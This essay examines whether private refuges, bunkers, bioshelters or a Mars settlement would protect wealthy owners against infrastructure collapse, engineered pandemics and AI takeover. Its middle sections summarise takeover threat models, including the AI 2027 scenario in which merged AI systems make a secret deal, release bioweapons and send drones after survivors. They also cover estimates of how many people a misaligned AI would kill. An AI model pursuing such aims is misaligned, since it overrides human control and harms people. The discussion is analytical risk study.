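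There is less research on infrastructure collapse. *No Place to Hide?* (2026), by Jehn, Rössler, Boyd and colleagues, reviewed 152 documents on which places could withstand global catastrophes, including large cyberattacks. They found no place that could withstand all of them. Their best candidates for withstanding infrastructure loss were Australia and New Zealand, but only if trade and cooperation continued. They also suggested Switzerland and Uruguay, inferring this from both countries' stable democracies, low inequality and plentiful hydroelectric power.

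The review found that advanced industry gives a country a better chance of preventing a collapse, while low use of technology makes a collapse easier to live with, and that countries rarely have both strengths. Farms that use few fertilisers and pesticides could keep their output roughly steady after a collapse. Old electricity grids can also have an advantage because staff can operate them by hand, as Ukrainian engineers did after Russian hackers disrupted the digital controls. A new luxury bunker with fingerprint locks and computer-controlled irrigation is vulnerable to the same kind of failure, and a wood stove and a hand pump would be better investments.

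Small islands rank poorly in the review because their economies are too small to support themselves. Some, such as Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands, might maintain traditional ways of life because they grow plenty of food. Their residents could be safer than a billionaire on a private island who relies on a weekly supply boat.

### New Zealand's diesel

New Zealand imports all its refined fuel because its only refinery has closed, and diesel runs the tractors, the milk tankers and nearly all the lorries that carry food. In 2026 the war with Iran strained this supply. Tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz almost stopped after the American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February. Newstalk ZB reported that about 80 per cent of the crude oil that normally passes through the strait goes to Asian refineries, which supply New Zealand.

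In April the government counted 51.5 days of diesel. But only 17.5 days' worth was in the country, with another 8.2 on ships in New Zealand's waters, according to Otago Daily Times' *Fuel stocks 'remain within expectations'*. The rest was still far out at sea. The government has since added a reserve of about 90 million litres, or roughly nine days' use, and New Zealand Government's *Diesel reserve extended to maintain fuel security* (2026) keeps it in place until August 2027. Together these come to

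17.5 + 8.2 + 9 = 34.7 days at the normal rate of use.

If rationing cut consumption to a quarter of normal, the diesel would last a little under five months. Larger stocks would need more tanks. According to *Fuel security*, by MBIE, the ministry responsible for energy, the country can store 434 million litres of diesel. That is about 41 days' normal use, and companies don't keep the tanks full.

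New Zealand never ran out of fuel in 2026 because ships kept arriving, but by October diesel cost 73.6 per cent more than in February, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand petrol, diesel prices up for 3rd consecutive month* (2026). A rich owner would hardly notice the price, but rationing would affect him more. In the most severe phase of the plan in the New Zealand Government's *Flexibility, adaptability key to Fuel Response Plan* (2026), emergency services, hospitals and utilities get as much fuel as they need. Food producers and freight firms also get uncapped access but must use less, while the general public faces limits on each purchase. A billionaire with a holiday house would be in the last group, but one who ran a working farm might count as a food producer.

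The plan covers a long shortage, such as losing a large share of imports for many months, which the government calls highly unlikely. A complete halt to tanker traffic would be worse. Jehn and colleagues also warn that fuel and medicine can quickly become a problem on islands that don't produce them, and New Zealand imports nearly all its medicines.

New Zealand has strengths that a bunker lacks. Most of its electricity comes from rivers, geothermal steam and wind, and in normal years it produces several times the food its people eat. According to the review, its farm soils may hold enough phosphorus for years or even decades. An owner who got across the border in time would share these benefits with five million other residents. But his estate would be only about as safe as the country around it, and its wall would do little to help him if the hospitals and milk collections stopped.

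### Who gives the orders when money stops working

Rushkoff describes a meeting in the desert with five rich men from technology investing and hedge funds, at least two of them billionaires. They had invited him to talk about the future of technology but asked him where to build their refuges. The head of a brokerage firm, who had nearly finished his own bunker, asked, "How do I maintain authority over my security force after the event?" The group spent the rest of the hour on that question. One man had arranged for a dozen Navy SEALs to come to his compound on a signal. The men considered putting combination locks on the food, making guards wear disciplinary collars, and building robot guards. When Rushkoff suggested treating the guards as friends now, the men rolled their eyes.

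A former bodyguard of a billionaire with a bunker told a BBC reporter that his team's first priority in a real disaster would be to "eliminate" the boss and take the bunker for themselves. The reporter said he didn't seem to be joking.

Both stories are anecdotes. Rushkoff names none of the five men, and the BBC doesn't identify the bodyguard, who may have enjoyed shocking a journalist about his old employer. The stories do show that at least a few people on both sides of the arrangement have thought about the problem, but they don't show how guards would behave.

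An owner would have good reason to fear his guards once police and courts stopped working. Guards don't rob their employer now because the police would arrest them, and he pays them partly because they could sue him. In a collapse, he would offer them protection and supplies in return for obedience, but neither side could enforce the deal, and only the guards would be armed.

Biosphere 2 is a small example of how an owner normally wins such a dispute. In April 1994 its owner, the Texas financier Bass, fell out with the people running the project. He obtained a court order, and federal marshals removed the managers from the site. Days later two members of the original crew broke seals and opened doors while the second crew was inside. The project fired them, and they later sued for breach of contract and won, according to Associated Press. Judges settled the main disputes, and without courts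 and marshals Bass would have had no means of getting his building back.

The guards' incentives depend on whether they expect the courts to return. Suppose the owner promises each guard $1 million if he is still alive when order comes back, and a guard thinks that seizing the refuge now is worth the equivalent of $300,000 to him. He does better to stay loyal as long as he puts the chance of recovery above

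300,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.3, or 30 per cent.

Fear of a murder trial lowers the threshold further. In a three-week blackout, nearly every guard would expect recovery, so the owner would be fairly safe. By the third year of a collapse, few might still expect it, and a promise of dollars would mean little. Rich people's experience of past disasters is therefore misleading. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the businessman James Reiss had a helicopter bring in Israeli guards to protect his house and his neighbours', the Wall Street Journal reported. The guards had no reason to turn on him, because banks were still working elsewhere.

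Money can stay in use even after a state fails. Somalia's government and central bank collapsed in 1991, but people kept using the old banknotes. The political scientist Ken Menkhaus has described how, in 1999, leading businessmen in Mogadishu who were tired of paying warlords hired away the warlords' fighters and put them under the control of local Islamic courts. The businessmen could do this because they still earned money from telephones, livestock and relatives abroad. But the arrangement didn't keep them in charge for good, because the courts became a political power of their own and took over the city in 2006.

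### Locks, robots, families and neighbours

If only the owner knows the combination to the food store, the guards have a reason not to kill him. But they also have a reason to imprison him and threaten his children until he reveals it, and a guard with a drill and a few free days may be able to open the store without him. The owner could rig the store to destroy itself, but the guards might not believe he would do it, because his own family would starve too. The guards are armed and would have to agree to wear control collars, and the owner would still be vulnerable while he slept.

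Robot guards are more plausible now than when the five men suggested them, because drones and four-legged machines can already patrol a fence and raise an alarm. Someone still has to charge them, repair them and maintain their software, and that person would have the power that human guards would otherwise have had. An owner who could do all this work himself would solve part of the problem, but only until he fell ill or ran out of parts. If an AI-driven cyberattack had caused the collapse, he would also have good reason to distrust any armed machine that had ever been online.

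Bringing the guards' families is more promising, because it leaves the guards with less to gain from getting rid of the owner's household. Suppose a refuge holds a year's food for a household of six and 12 guards. If the guards get rid of the household, the food lasts them 18 months. If each guard instead brings a partner and two children, and the owner stores a year's food for all 54 people, getting rid of the household would stretch the food by only about six weeks. The guards would also be putting their own families at risk in a gunfight. The extra food is about eight tonnes of rice and beans, which is cheap.

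The owner would give up some control, though, because the refuge would now contain 48 people who owe him little and would expect a say in how it runs. He might keep his influence if he had useful skills or people liked him. Roman history suggests that generosity alone would not be enough. In AD 193 the imperial guards murdered the emperor Pertinax, who had tried to restore discipline among them. They then offered the throne to the highest bidder, and Didius Julianus won by promising each guard 25,000 sesterces. He lasted 66 days, because the guards would not fight for him when a rival general marched on Rome.

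Some refuges avoid employing guards by making everyone a member. Fortitude Ranch in West Virginia charges between $2,000 and $20,000 to join, plus $1,000 a person, according to RTÉ's *Bunker Mentality*. Members share an interest in defending the place, but they don't have to obey any one person. Such a refuge might keep a billionaire alive, but he would not be in charge.

Sharing with neighbours applies the same idea on a larger scale. JC Cole, a former president of the American chamber of commerce in Latvia, showed Rushkoff a New Jersey farm he was developing as a refuge for investors. It had fences, guard dogs and shooting practice, but Cole worried less about armed gangs than about "the woman at the end of the driveway holding a baby". He wanted a network of local farms so that fewer hungry people would come to the gate. He was asking investors for $3 million each but had found none when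 Rushkoff wrote about him.

Feeding the neighbours would be surprisingly cheap for a billionaire. About 73,000 people live on Kauai, and Hawaii imports most of its food. At 230 kilograms each, a year's dry food for all of them comes to about 16,800 tonnes. If it cost $2 a kilogram, packed to last, the total would be

16,800,000 × $2 = $33.6 million,

or about 11 per cent of the $300 million at which Fortune values Zuckerberg's property there. Warehouses and distribution would add to the cost, and someone would have to replace the food every couple of decades. Even so, an owner who is really afraid of hungry crowds could buy a great deal of safety this way. A public food store would also be useful after an ordinary hurricane.

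### What people do after disasters

The five men assumed that angry mobs would form once order broke down, but sociologists who study disasters have mostly found otherwise. Enrico Quarantelli and his colleagues at the Disaster Research Center, which he co-founded in 1963, sent teams to hundreds of floods, earthquakes and explosions. They found that panic and looting were uncommon, and that neighbours usually did most of the early rescue work. In New Orleans, officials and reporters described widespread murder and rape in the shelters, but later checks did not bear out most of the worst stories. *Rising to the Challenges of a Catastrophe* (Rodríguez, Trainor and Quarantelli, 2006) found that most people there had helped one another, though looting did occur.

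Some of the violence in New Orleans came from frightened, armed people who believed those stories. Police officers shot six unarmed people on the Danziger Bridge, killing two, and white residents who had barricaded the Algiers Point neighbourhood shot at Black men passing through. Lee Clarke and Caron Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, argue that people in authority sometimes panic because they expect the public to turn on them. An owner who expects a mob could create the same danger by posting nervous guards at his gate, as the residents of Phoenix did with their roadblocks in 2021.

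Most of this research covers days and weeks in which people can expect outside help, so it is less informative about a collapse that lasts for years everywhere at once. The closest evidence comes from famines, sieges and blockades. In *Social Responses during Severe Food Shortages and Famine*, Robert Dirks (1980) compared many famines and found that people often became more generous at first, then shared only with close relatives as hunger continued, and near the end stopped sharing even within families. An owner with full stores would therefore do best to share early, while the neighbours still had some food and cooperation was easy to organise.

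Several years of hardship don't always break a society apart. Cuba lost most of its imported oil and much of its food when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Franco and colleagues (2013) report in *Population-wide weight loss and regain in relation to diabetes burden and cardiovascular mortality in Cuba 1980–2010* that adults lost roughly five kilograms on average during the early 1990s. Cuban society held together, but it had a strong and repressive government, a rationing system that reached every household, and far less inequality than the places where billionaires build refuges. Jehn and colleagues found that low inequality and trust in institutions helped societies get through past disasters. That is a bad sign for an owner whose estate is the most visible sign of inequality in the district.

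Sarajevo, the Bosnian capital, offers evidence about armed protectors. Serb forces besieged the city for nearly four years from 1992. Residents shared wood stoves and water, and relief flights brought in much of their food. Because the government had few soldiers at first, criminal gangs did some of the early fighting, as Peter Andreas describes in *Blue Helmets and Black Markets* (2008). The gang leaders became heroes, but the gangs also robbed residents, ran the black market and forced people to dig trenches under fire. Residents got rid of them only because the city still had a government with more guns, which sent troops and police against the gangs in October 1993. One of the best-known leaders, Mušan Topalović, died in custody.

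## Would any refuge hold against a hostile AI?

In a long infrastructure collapse, nobody is hunting the owner of a refuge, and the danger fades if the power comes back. In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems gain control that humans can't take back, and those systems might also search for survivors. How much a refuge could protect its owner would then depend mostly on the systems' aims.

| Aim of the AI system | What happens to most people | Could a refuge change the owner's fate? |
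|---|---|---|
| To remove all humans | They die | It might delay his death |
| To use the planet without regard for people | Many or all die as a side effect | Only until his supplies run out, if the damage is permanent |
| To hold control and leave people alive | They live without power | No, he lives either way |
| To win a fight with rival AI systems or states | Some or many die in the fighting | Yes, if the fighting ends and he can live outside again |

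Nobody has observed any of these outcomes, so the probabilities people give for them are personal guesses. These guesses are useful mainly for showing which assumptions would make a refuge worth having.

### The case that nobody survives

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Soares had already argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that even a system merely indifferent to people would kill them, because the energy in living things and in sunlight is useful for almost any aim. A system that surrounded the sun with collectors would freeze the Earth without attacking anyone. Soares added that people who had built one superintelligence might build another, and that killing them would be easier than watching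 them forever.

A bunker offers little protection against either danger. On a frozen planet, it would keep people alive only until their supplies ran out. The second danger is greatest for refuge owners in the AI industry, because a bunker for OpenAI's scientists, like the one Sutskever proposed, would hold the people most able to build a rival AI.

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, has two endings. In one, American and Chinese developers keep racing, their AI systems strike a secret deal, and a merged system called Consensus-1 replaces them in 2029. In 2030, Consensus-1 uses biological weapons that quietly infect almost everyone and then kill most people within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, including people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

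The bunkers in this story keep the disease out, as intended, but fail when the attacker returns. Owners also have no reason to be inside, because just before the attack most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and early investors in the new robot factories are trillionaires. The scenario's creators wrote that they weren't particularly attached to it and had explored many other branches, so the passage illustrates how a bunker might fail and doesn't forecast the method of attack.

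The pseudonymous writer A. Nobody applied the argument to billionaires in a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The writer argues that a bunker owner can wait out an asteroid strike because there will be a world to return to, but that a hostile AI would leave none. The writer adds that bunkers need spare parts and specialists, and that the AI would find any shelter recorded anywhere. It would also leave no survivors, the writer claims, because even one would be a risk.

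That last step is the weakest, because hunting down the final survivors also uses resources, and a system that tried to remove every risk, however small, would never finish. The essay ends with ChatGPT agreeing that nobody could escape, but this adds little because the question had told it to assume an AI that was trying to wipe out humanity and did not intend to leave survivors. Altman, whose stockpile is the best known in the industry, said in 2023 that none of it would help if AGI went wrong.

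### Could an AI system reach everyone?

Killing everyone is physically difficult. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article for Scientific American, Vermeer (2025) describes how he studied this difficulty with an engineer and a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They began with the hypothesis that no scenario makes AI conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change, and left aside whether it would try.

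*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report, concludes that nuclear war would most likely leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Ordinary global warming would too, because people could move towards the poles. The report does not rule out extinction from a combination of pathogens, or from a large release of industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. Neither could happen by accident, because the AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help, hide what it was doing, and keep operating after human society collapsed.

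Isolated communities were the main obstacle to extinction by disease. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. That is reassuring for the species, but an individual's chance of surviving would be only one in 10,000. A remote, sealed refuge might improve those odds a great deal, but an AI that could keep operating after the collapse would then look for the communities that had isolated themselves. A refuge would only delay the harm from the gases, which stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years.

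Researchers at an existential-risk group replied that RAND had used the wrong threshold, because conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 per cent of the country's 9 million people, and the Netherlands surrendered. Once an AI had gained control in a similar way, it could kill the rest by any method and at any pace. The critics also saw no reason why a system much cleverer than RAND's researchers would limit itself to the three methods they had studied.

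The Dutch army was already losing when the bombs fell, so the bombing alone does not explain the surrender. The critics' point about time matters more for a refuge, because its owner would have to outlast an occupier with no deadline, and stored food would eventually run out.

The German occupation of the Netherlands offers some evidence about hiding. The Germans murdered about three-quarters of the country's 140,000 Jews. Between 25,000 and 30,000 went into hiding, and more than half of them survived. Other people fed them and kept quiet, the searchers missed many of them, and Allied armies ended the occupation after five years. Someone hiding from an AI that controlled cameras, payment records and drones could expect worse odds, and there might be no army coming to rescue them.

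### A planet remade for machines

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how certain extinction would be. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive, on average, and have a 25 per cent chance of killing everyone. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative. His argument depends on how few resources an AI would need to spare people.

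An AI with complete power might expand its industry as fast as possible, and the heat, pollution and mining could make the Earth uninhabitable. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay this expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even a very slight wish to keep people alive could be enough for it to do so.

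He thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have at least that slight wish. It might come from training, or from a deal with other powerful beings, such as aliens, who cared about human survival. But he gives a 20 per cent chance that a slight wish would not be enough, because the AI was impatient, was racing its rivals or simply never got round to it. The chance that a slight wish exists and is enough is therefore

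0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or about 70 per cent.

The AI might also care a good deal about people, or might not want to expand quickly. After allowing for both possibilities, Greenblatt estimates about a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity and a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

A reader who accepted this argument's structure could not put the chance of even slight concern above 10 to 15 per cent. At 15 per cent, the same multiplication gives 0.12 instead of 0.68. Most of the disagreement about extinction comes from this input, which nobody can measure because no existing AI system has the kind of power that would test it.

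Soares thinks making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit would be almost as hard as making it fully share human values. He also thinks a system with some fondness for humans might replace them with an optimised imitation. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to his essay, thought Soares was far too confident about the psychology of advanced AI. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend much more than that on preserving the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in.

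A private bunker hardly matters in this dispute. If the expansion ruined the planet for good, the owner would die when his stores ran out. If the AI cared slightly about people, Greenblatt notes, it might still boil the oceans but keep people alive in a shelter. The AI would then decide who lived there, so owning a private bunker might not help.

### Alive but without power

An AI might also take control without killing many people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls this permanent disempowerment and distinguishes it from extinction and from an irreversible collapse of civilisation. Humanity would lose meaningful influence over its future and any realistic way of getting it back, but people could remain healthy and prosperous.

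Refuges are meant to keep people alive, but in this case the owner would live anyway, and he would lose his company and his influence whether he stayed in San Francisco or flew to New Zealand. A hidden estate might give him some privacy, but it could also attract attention if the AI was guarding against people building a rival. One participant in the discussion of Soares's essay argued that a society of advanced AI systems could easily provide several superintelligent guards for every human being. Guarding people that closely would make it easier to let them live, but it would also make it harder for them to hide.

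### Caught in the fighting

Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, and thinks war between AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die afterwards. One side in a war might seize land and energy that people need because developing even a few days faster could win it a much larger share of everything, though the same few days would gain almost nothing for AI systems as a whole. He also thinks a fairly weak AI might kill many people because it couldn't otherwise be sure of controlling them.

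Greenblatt adds that failed takeover attempts could kill many people too, especially if many rogue systems existed and one of them stood to gain from a pandemic. A refuge would be most useful after a failed attempt, because humans would keep control and the owner would have a society to return to. Stopping the attempt could also be dangerous. In the most severe incidents that *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* considers, governments would shut down power and other critical infrastructure despite catastrophic harm to the public. A household with stored food and its own electricity would then be much better off than its neighbours.

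Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks attacks would be more likely to fail than AI 2027 suggests. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though the scenario expects cures for most diseases before the attack. If one AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest AI can install filters, lamps and sensors in buildings.

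He estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these make

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

Someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction in transmission would lower that to one at most, so an outbreak would not grow. Buterin still expects a biological war with an AI to be extremely dangerous, but he argues that a high chance of partial failure would deter an AI from attacking if it already held a powerful position that it could lose.

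Defence could work only if the AI did not already control all the police and armies, could not hack everyone's defences at once, and had not persuaded people that they need no defences. Buterin accepts that defence becomes unrealistic if one developer gets very far ahead. He also wants people to have their own AI systems that are loyal to them. In a discussion titled *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answered that in the racing ending humanity never works out how to build such a system. They therefore disagree partly about whether anyone would have a trustworthy AI on their side when the attack came.

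A private refuge can't provide the deterrence Buterin describes. Filters might make an attack pointless if most of the world's buildings had them, but if only one mansion did, an attack would still kill nearly everyone outside it. The mansion's filters could help its occupants only once an attack had begun.

### Where shelter decides who lives

A refuge affects its owner's survival only if many people die but some survive. If everyone dies, the owner does too, and if hardly anyone dies, the owner would probably have been safe at home. Another reader of Greenblatt's notes gave a 29 per cent chance that humanity dies out or that a tiny remnant survives in zoo-like conditions, an 8 per cent chance that superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills under 1 per cent.

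The reader thinks the middle case, in which an AI kills some people and spares others, is unlikely, partly because of an analogy with plane crashes. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few fall in between. In the same way, an AI able to kill billions would soon be able to kill the rest. People who saw the oceans about to boil would also fight until they stopped the AI or it wiped them out. The analogy is loose, since wars and pandemics have usually killed some people and spared others, but human enemies have never had the means to kill everybody.

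Suppose half of humanity dies, on average, in the middle case. Suppose too that the refuge works with probability 0.33, the figure for five conditions that each hold with probability 0.8. Then it reduces the owner's risk of death by

0.08 × 0.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points.

His total risk falls from about 33 per cent to about 32. Even a perfect refuge would cut it by only about four percentage points, plus less than one more in the case where under 1 per cent of people die.

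Greenblatt's estimates assume that a takeover has happened, so comparing the two requires putting the reader's on the same basis. The reader gives 89 per cent as the expected share of people killed in a takeover, which fits if takeovers make up the first two cases:

(29 + 4) ÷ 37 ≈ 0.89.

The table shows the owner's risk of death after a takeover under each view, assuming that without the refuge he would be as likely to die as anyone else.

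| View | Chance that everyone dies | Risk without a refuge | Risk with a refuge that works one time in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain extinction | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |
| The reader's reply | 78% | 89% | 86% |
| Greenblatt | 25% | 51% | 43% |

The first row simplifies the view of Yudkowsky and Soares. The second row counts the zoo-like remnant as extinction, because the AI would choose who belonged to it. On Greenblatt's numbers, the refuge lowers the risk of death by eight or nine percentage points, which many people would pay a lot for. That estimate is probably too high, because some of the deaths he expects come from industrial expansion, and a bunker might only postpone those. The one-in-three figure also doesn't account for an AI that hunts for survivors.

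The reader's categories may leave out a case that matters to refuge owners. If 99.5 per cent of people died and the rest survived freely in remote places, none of the three cases would quite fit. A commenter on Soares's essay had guessed that, after a takeover, an AI would have a 50 per cent chance of killing more than 99 per cent of people, and that two-thirds of those cases would end in extinction. The chance that a few people survive such a disaster is then

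0.5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.17.

The commenter later decided that mass death was notably less likely than this. A refuge could be worth more than the table implies if most of the few survivors were people in shelters, but it would be worth nothing if they were people an AI had decided to keep alive.

### Sealed shelters against an engineered pandemic

Sealed shelters make most sense against a pandemic, because a virus can't search for a way in. Filters clean the air before it reaches the occupants. HEPA filters, the type hospitals use, let through no more than about 0.03 per cent of the particles that are hardest to catch, so a person breathing only filtered air inhales about one 3,300th of the particles they would inhale outside. If 1 per cent of the air leaks in around a door, that rises to about one 97th. Builders therefore use a fan to keep the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, so that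 air leaks outwards.

Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?* summarises a Business Insider report by Rob Price, who interviewed an AI researcher identified by the pseudonym Henry. Henry sees a roughly 50 per cent chance that within a few years AI will become advanced enough to threaten humanity. He wants to build a shelter with HEPA filters and three years of food to protect himself from pathogens created by AI or with its help.

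Ulrik Horn founded Fønix to sell shelters of this kind for $39,000 each, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. The price is less than 2 per cent of what Hubbard says Zuckerberg's shelter cost. James Norris, another entrepreneur, has built what he calls a survival sanctuary at a secret location in Southeast Asia and offers to help other people build their own. He also wants developers to halt advanced AI until they can prove it is safe. Both men earn money from the fear they describe, but people with no financial interest in shelters also worry about engineered disease.

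Horn is particularly concerned about mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules natural life uses. He thinks AI could make it possible to create them within five to ten years. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that human immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and recommended that nobody create them.

The hardest part of using a bioshelter is getting in uninfected. If a disease spread for weeks without symptoms, an owner who waited for news of an outbreak might carry it inside. He would need to live there already, or keep each newcomer in a separate room with its own air until tests came back clear. Staff who went home every evening could also bring the disease in.

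The owner would also have to be able to stay inside long enough. The 30 days of filtered air in Hubbard's better shelters would run out long before a year-long pandemic ended. Henry's three years of food would be ample if the outside world could still make vaccines, as it did within a year of identifying the virus that causes COVID-19. If the disease had killed most scientists, the owner would have to wait until it died out. Mirror bacteria might persist in soil and water and make it unsafe ever to leave.

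These shelters protect people against a disease, whoever made it. They would work well if a terrorist had used AI to design the pathogen, or if a rogue AI had released it and failed to follow up the attack. If a capable AI had released the disease as the first stage of a plan, the shelter would protect its owner only until the second stage.

### How few people could start again

Luisa Rodriguez, who studied recovery from collapse for the Forethought Foundation, thinks 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of men and women, would have enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. But survivors would also face failed harvests, storms and disease, so she estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not below a threshold somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 people. She describes the work as a first step.

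Her main reason for optimism is that survivors would be scattered. Suppose 8 million people remain in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is

0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,000.

If the same 8 million people live in 80 groups of 100,000, and each group still has a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that every group dies out rises to 45 per cent. Rodriguez thinks 99 per cent is implausibly pessimistic for groups that large.

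A hostile AI would undermine the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. A drought in one valley has little effect on the harvest on another continent, but one system hunting survivors would threaten every group at once. If there were a 10 per cent chance that it could find and kill them all, the chance of extinction would be at least 10 per cent, however many groups there were. Rodriguez's estimates apply better to a takeover that failed, or to a war between AI systems that left the survivors alone.

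Even then, subsistence farmers might be better placed to survive than people with bunkers. Rodriguez expects leftover food to last one to ten years, after which people would have to farm, fish or hunt. She cites the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 well-supplied explorers died in the Arctic while the local Inuit lived there as they always had. She estimates that there are one to two billion subsistence farmers in the world and expects many millions of them to have the skills and land to carry on without modern systems. A billionaire with three years of food would have to learn those skills before it ran out.

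The owner would also need other people. A refuge for 20 is far below Rodriguez's minimum of 100, and even the Kansas silo and the Vivos shelter in Indiana would fall short. She thinks small groups of survivors could probably find one another across distances as large as England, especially if they had radios and vehicles. Her main doubts are whether they would want to, since each group might fear catching a disease from the others, and how often disasters would strike in the meantime. Keeping the refuge secret would also hide it from other survivors, whom the owner's grandchildren would need as partners.

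## Would a settlement on Mars be a backup against AI?

If a hostile AI could search the whole Earth for survivors, another planet might look safer. Elon Musk has wanted a settlement on Mars for most of SpaceX's history, though usually because of dangers other than AI. Jenkins (2017), in *How Elon Musk Plans to Create a ‘Self-Sustaining City’ on Mars*, summarised a paper in which Musk argued that humanity will go extinct unless it colonises another planet. In May 2025 Musk told Fox News that Mars was "life insurance for life collectively", giving the example that the Sun will eventually burn up the Earth, though not for hundreds of millions of years.

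SpaceX made the same case to investors before its shares went on sale in June 2026. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it promised "species-level redundancy", so that humans would not go extinct as the dinosaurs did. It treated AI as part of the mission, not as one of the threats. SpaceX is also building advanced AI itself. It bought Musk's AI company, xAI, in February, and in the first quarter of 2026 it made capital investments of $7.7 billion in AI and $1.05 billion in its space business.

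### What Hassabis told Musk

Musk has sometimes also described Mars as a refuge from AI. Around 2012 he gave Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, a tour of SpaceX's rocket factory. According to Maureen Dowd's 2017 Vanity Fair article, reprinted in Financial Advisor, Musk said that colonising other planets was the most important project in the world, and Hassabis said the same of his own work on superintelligence. Musk replied that one reason to colonise Mars was to give people a bolt-hole if AI turned on them. Hassabis said the AI would follow them there.

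Other accounts differ on who brought up AI. In *The control key* (Readly, 2023), a Time article that draws on Hassabis's memories, Musk talks about world war, an asteroid strike and the collapse of civilisation, and Hassabis tells him to add AI to the list. In the New York Times version, as summarised by Gizmodo, Musk talks about overpopulation and other dangers, and Hassabis answers that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow. Musk reportedly had no reply, and soon afterwards he invested in DeepMind. If the later accounts are right, Musk had not chosen Mars with AI in mind, and Hassabis raised the danger of AI together with the objection that it could follow people there.

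Peter Thiel thinks the objection changed Musk's plans. He told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025 that Musk "went quiet" when Hassabis raised it and took until 2024 to process it, according to a transcript extract on the blog New Savanna (2025). Thiel described Mars as a political project to build an alternative society. He said that by 2024 Musk had come to believe that "the socialist US government, the woke AI" would follow the settlers, UnHerd (2025) reported. Thiel's account describes a fear of living under somebody else's politics rather than a fear of extinction.

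Douthat replied that Musk might still believe in Mars and had only decided to win a political fight at home first. Musk's later behaviour fits Douthat's reading better. In January 2026 SpaceX's board granted him a billion shares. He gets all of them only if the company reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and Mars has a permanent colony of at least a million people, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026). But the award is weak evidence of what he expects, because he held 85.1 per cent of the votes and the shares cost him nothing if the colony never exists.

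### Where the rockets stand in late 2026

Ships can fly to Mars efficiently only once every 26 months, when the planets line up, so a ship that misses one of these chances usually has to wait more than two years.

| When Musk spoke | Target | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Cargo ships to Mars in 2022, a crew in 2024 | Neither flew |
| 2024 | Five uncrewed ships in 2026, a crew in 2028 | No ship flew in 2026 |
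| 2025 | A "50/50" chance of a flight in 2026 | No ship flew in 2026 |
| February 2026 | Work on a Mars city to start in five to seven years | Still ahead |

The next opportunity to launch to Mars opens in late 2028, according to *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (2026). Starship, the rocket that SpaceX is building for the trip, first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its 14th test flight. Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026) reported that the launch tower caught the returning upper stage on the next flight. SpaceX lost the booster on that flight. The company has not yet refueled a ship in orbit, according to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15* (2026). Starship burns nearly all its propellant getting to orbit, so it can't reach the Moon or Mars until other Starships have refilled it.

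In February 2026 Musk announced that the Moon would come first. SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026) reports that he wrote that a "self-growing city" might take less than ten years there and more than 20 on Mars, because ships can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two. The date for a Moon landing has also slipped. Countryman (2026) reported a target of March 2027 for an uncrewed landing, but by October the schedule in *SpaceX готовит высадку на Луну уже в 2027 году* (2026) put the first landing at the end of that year.

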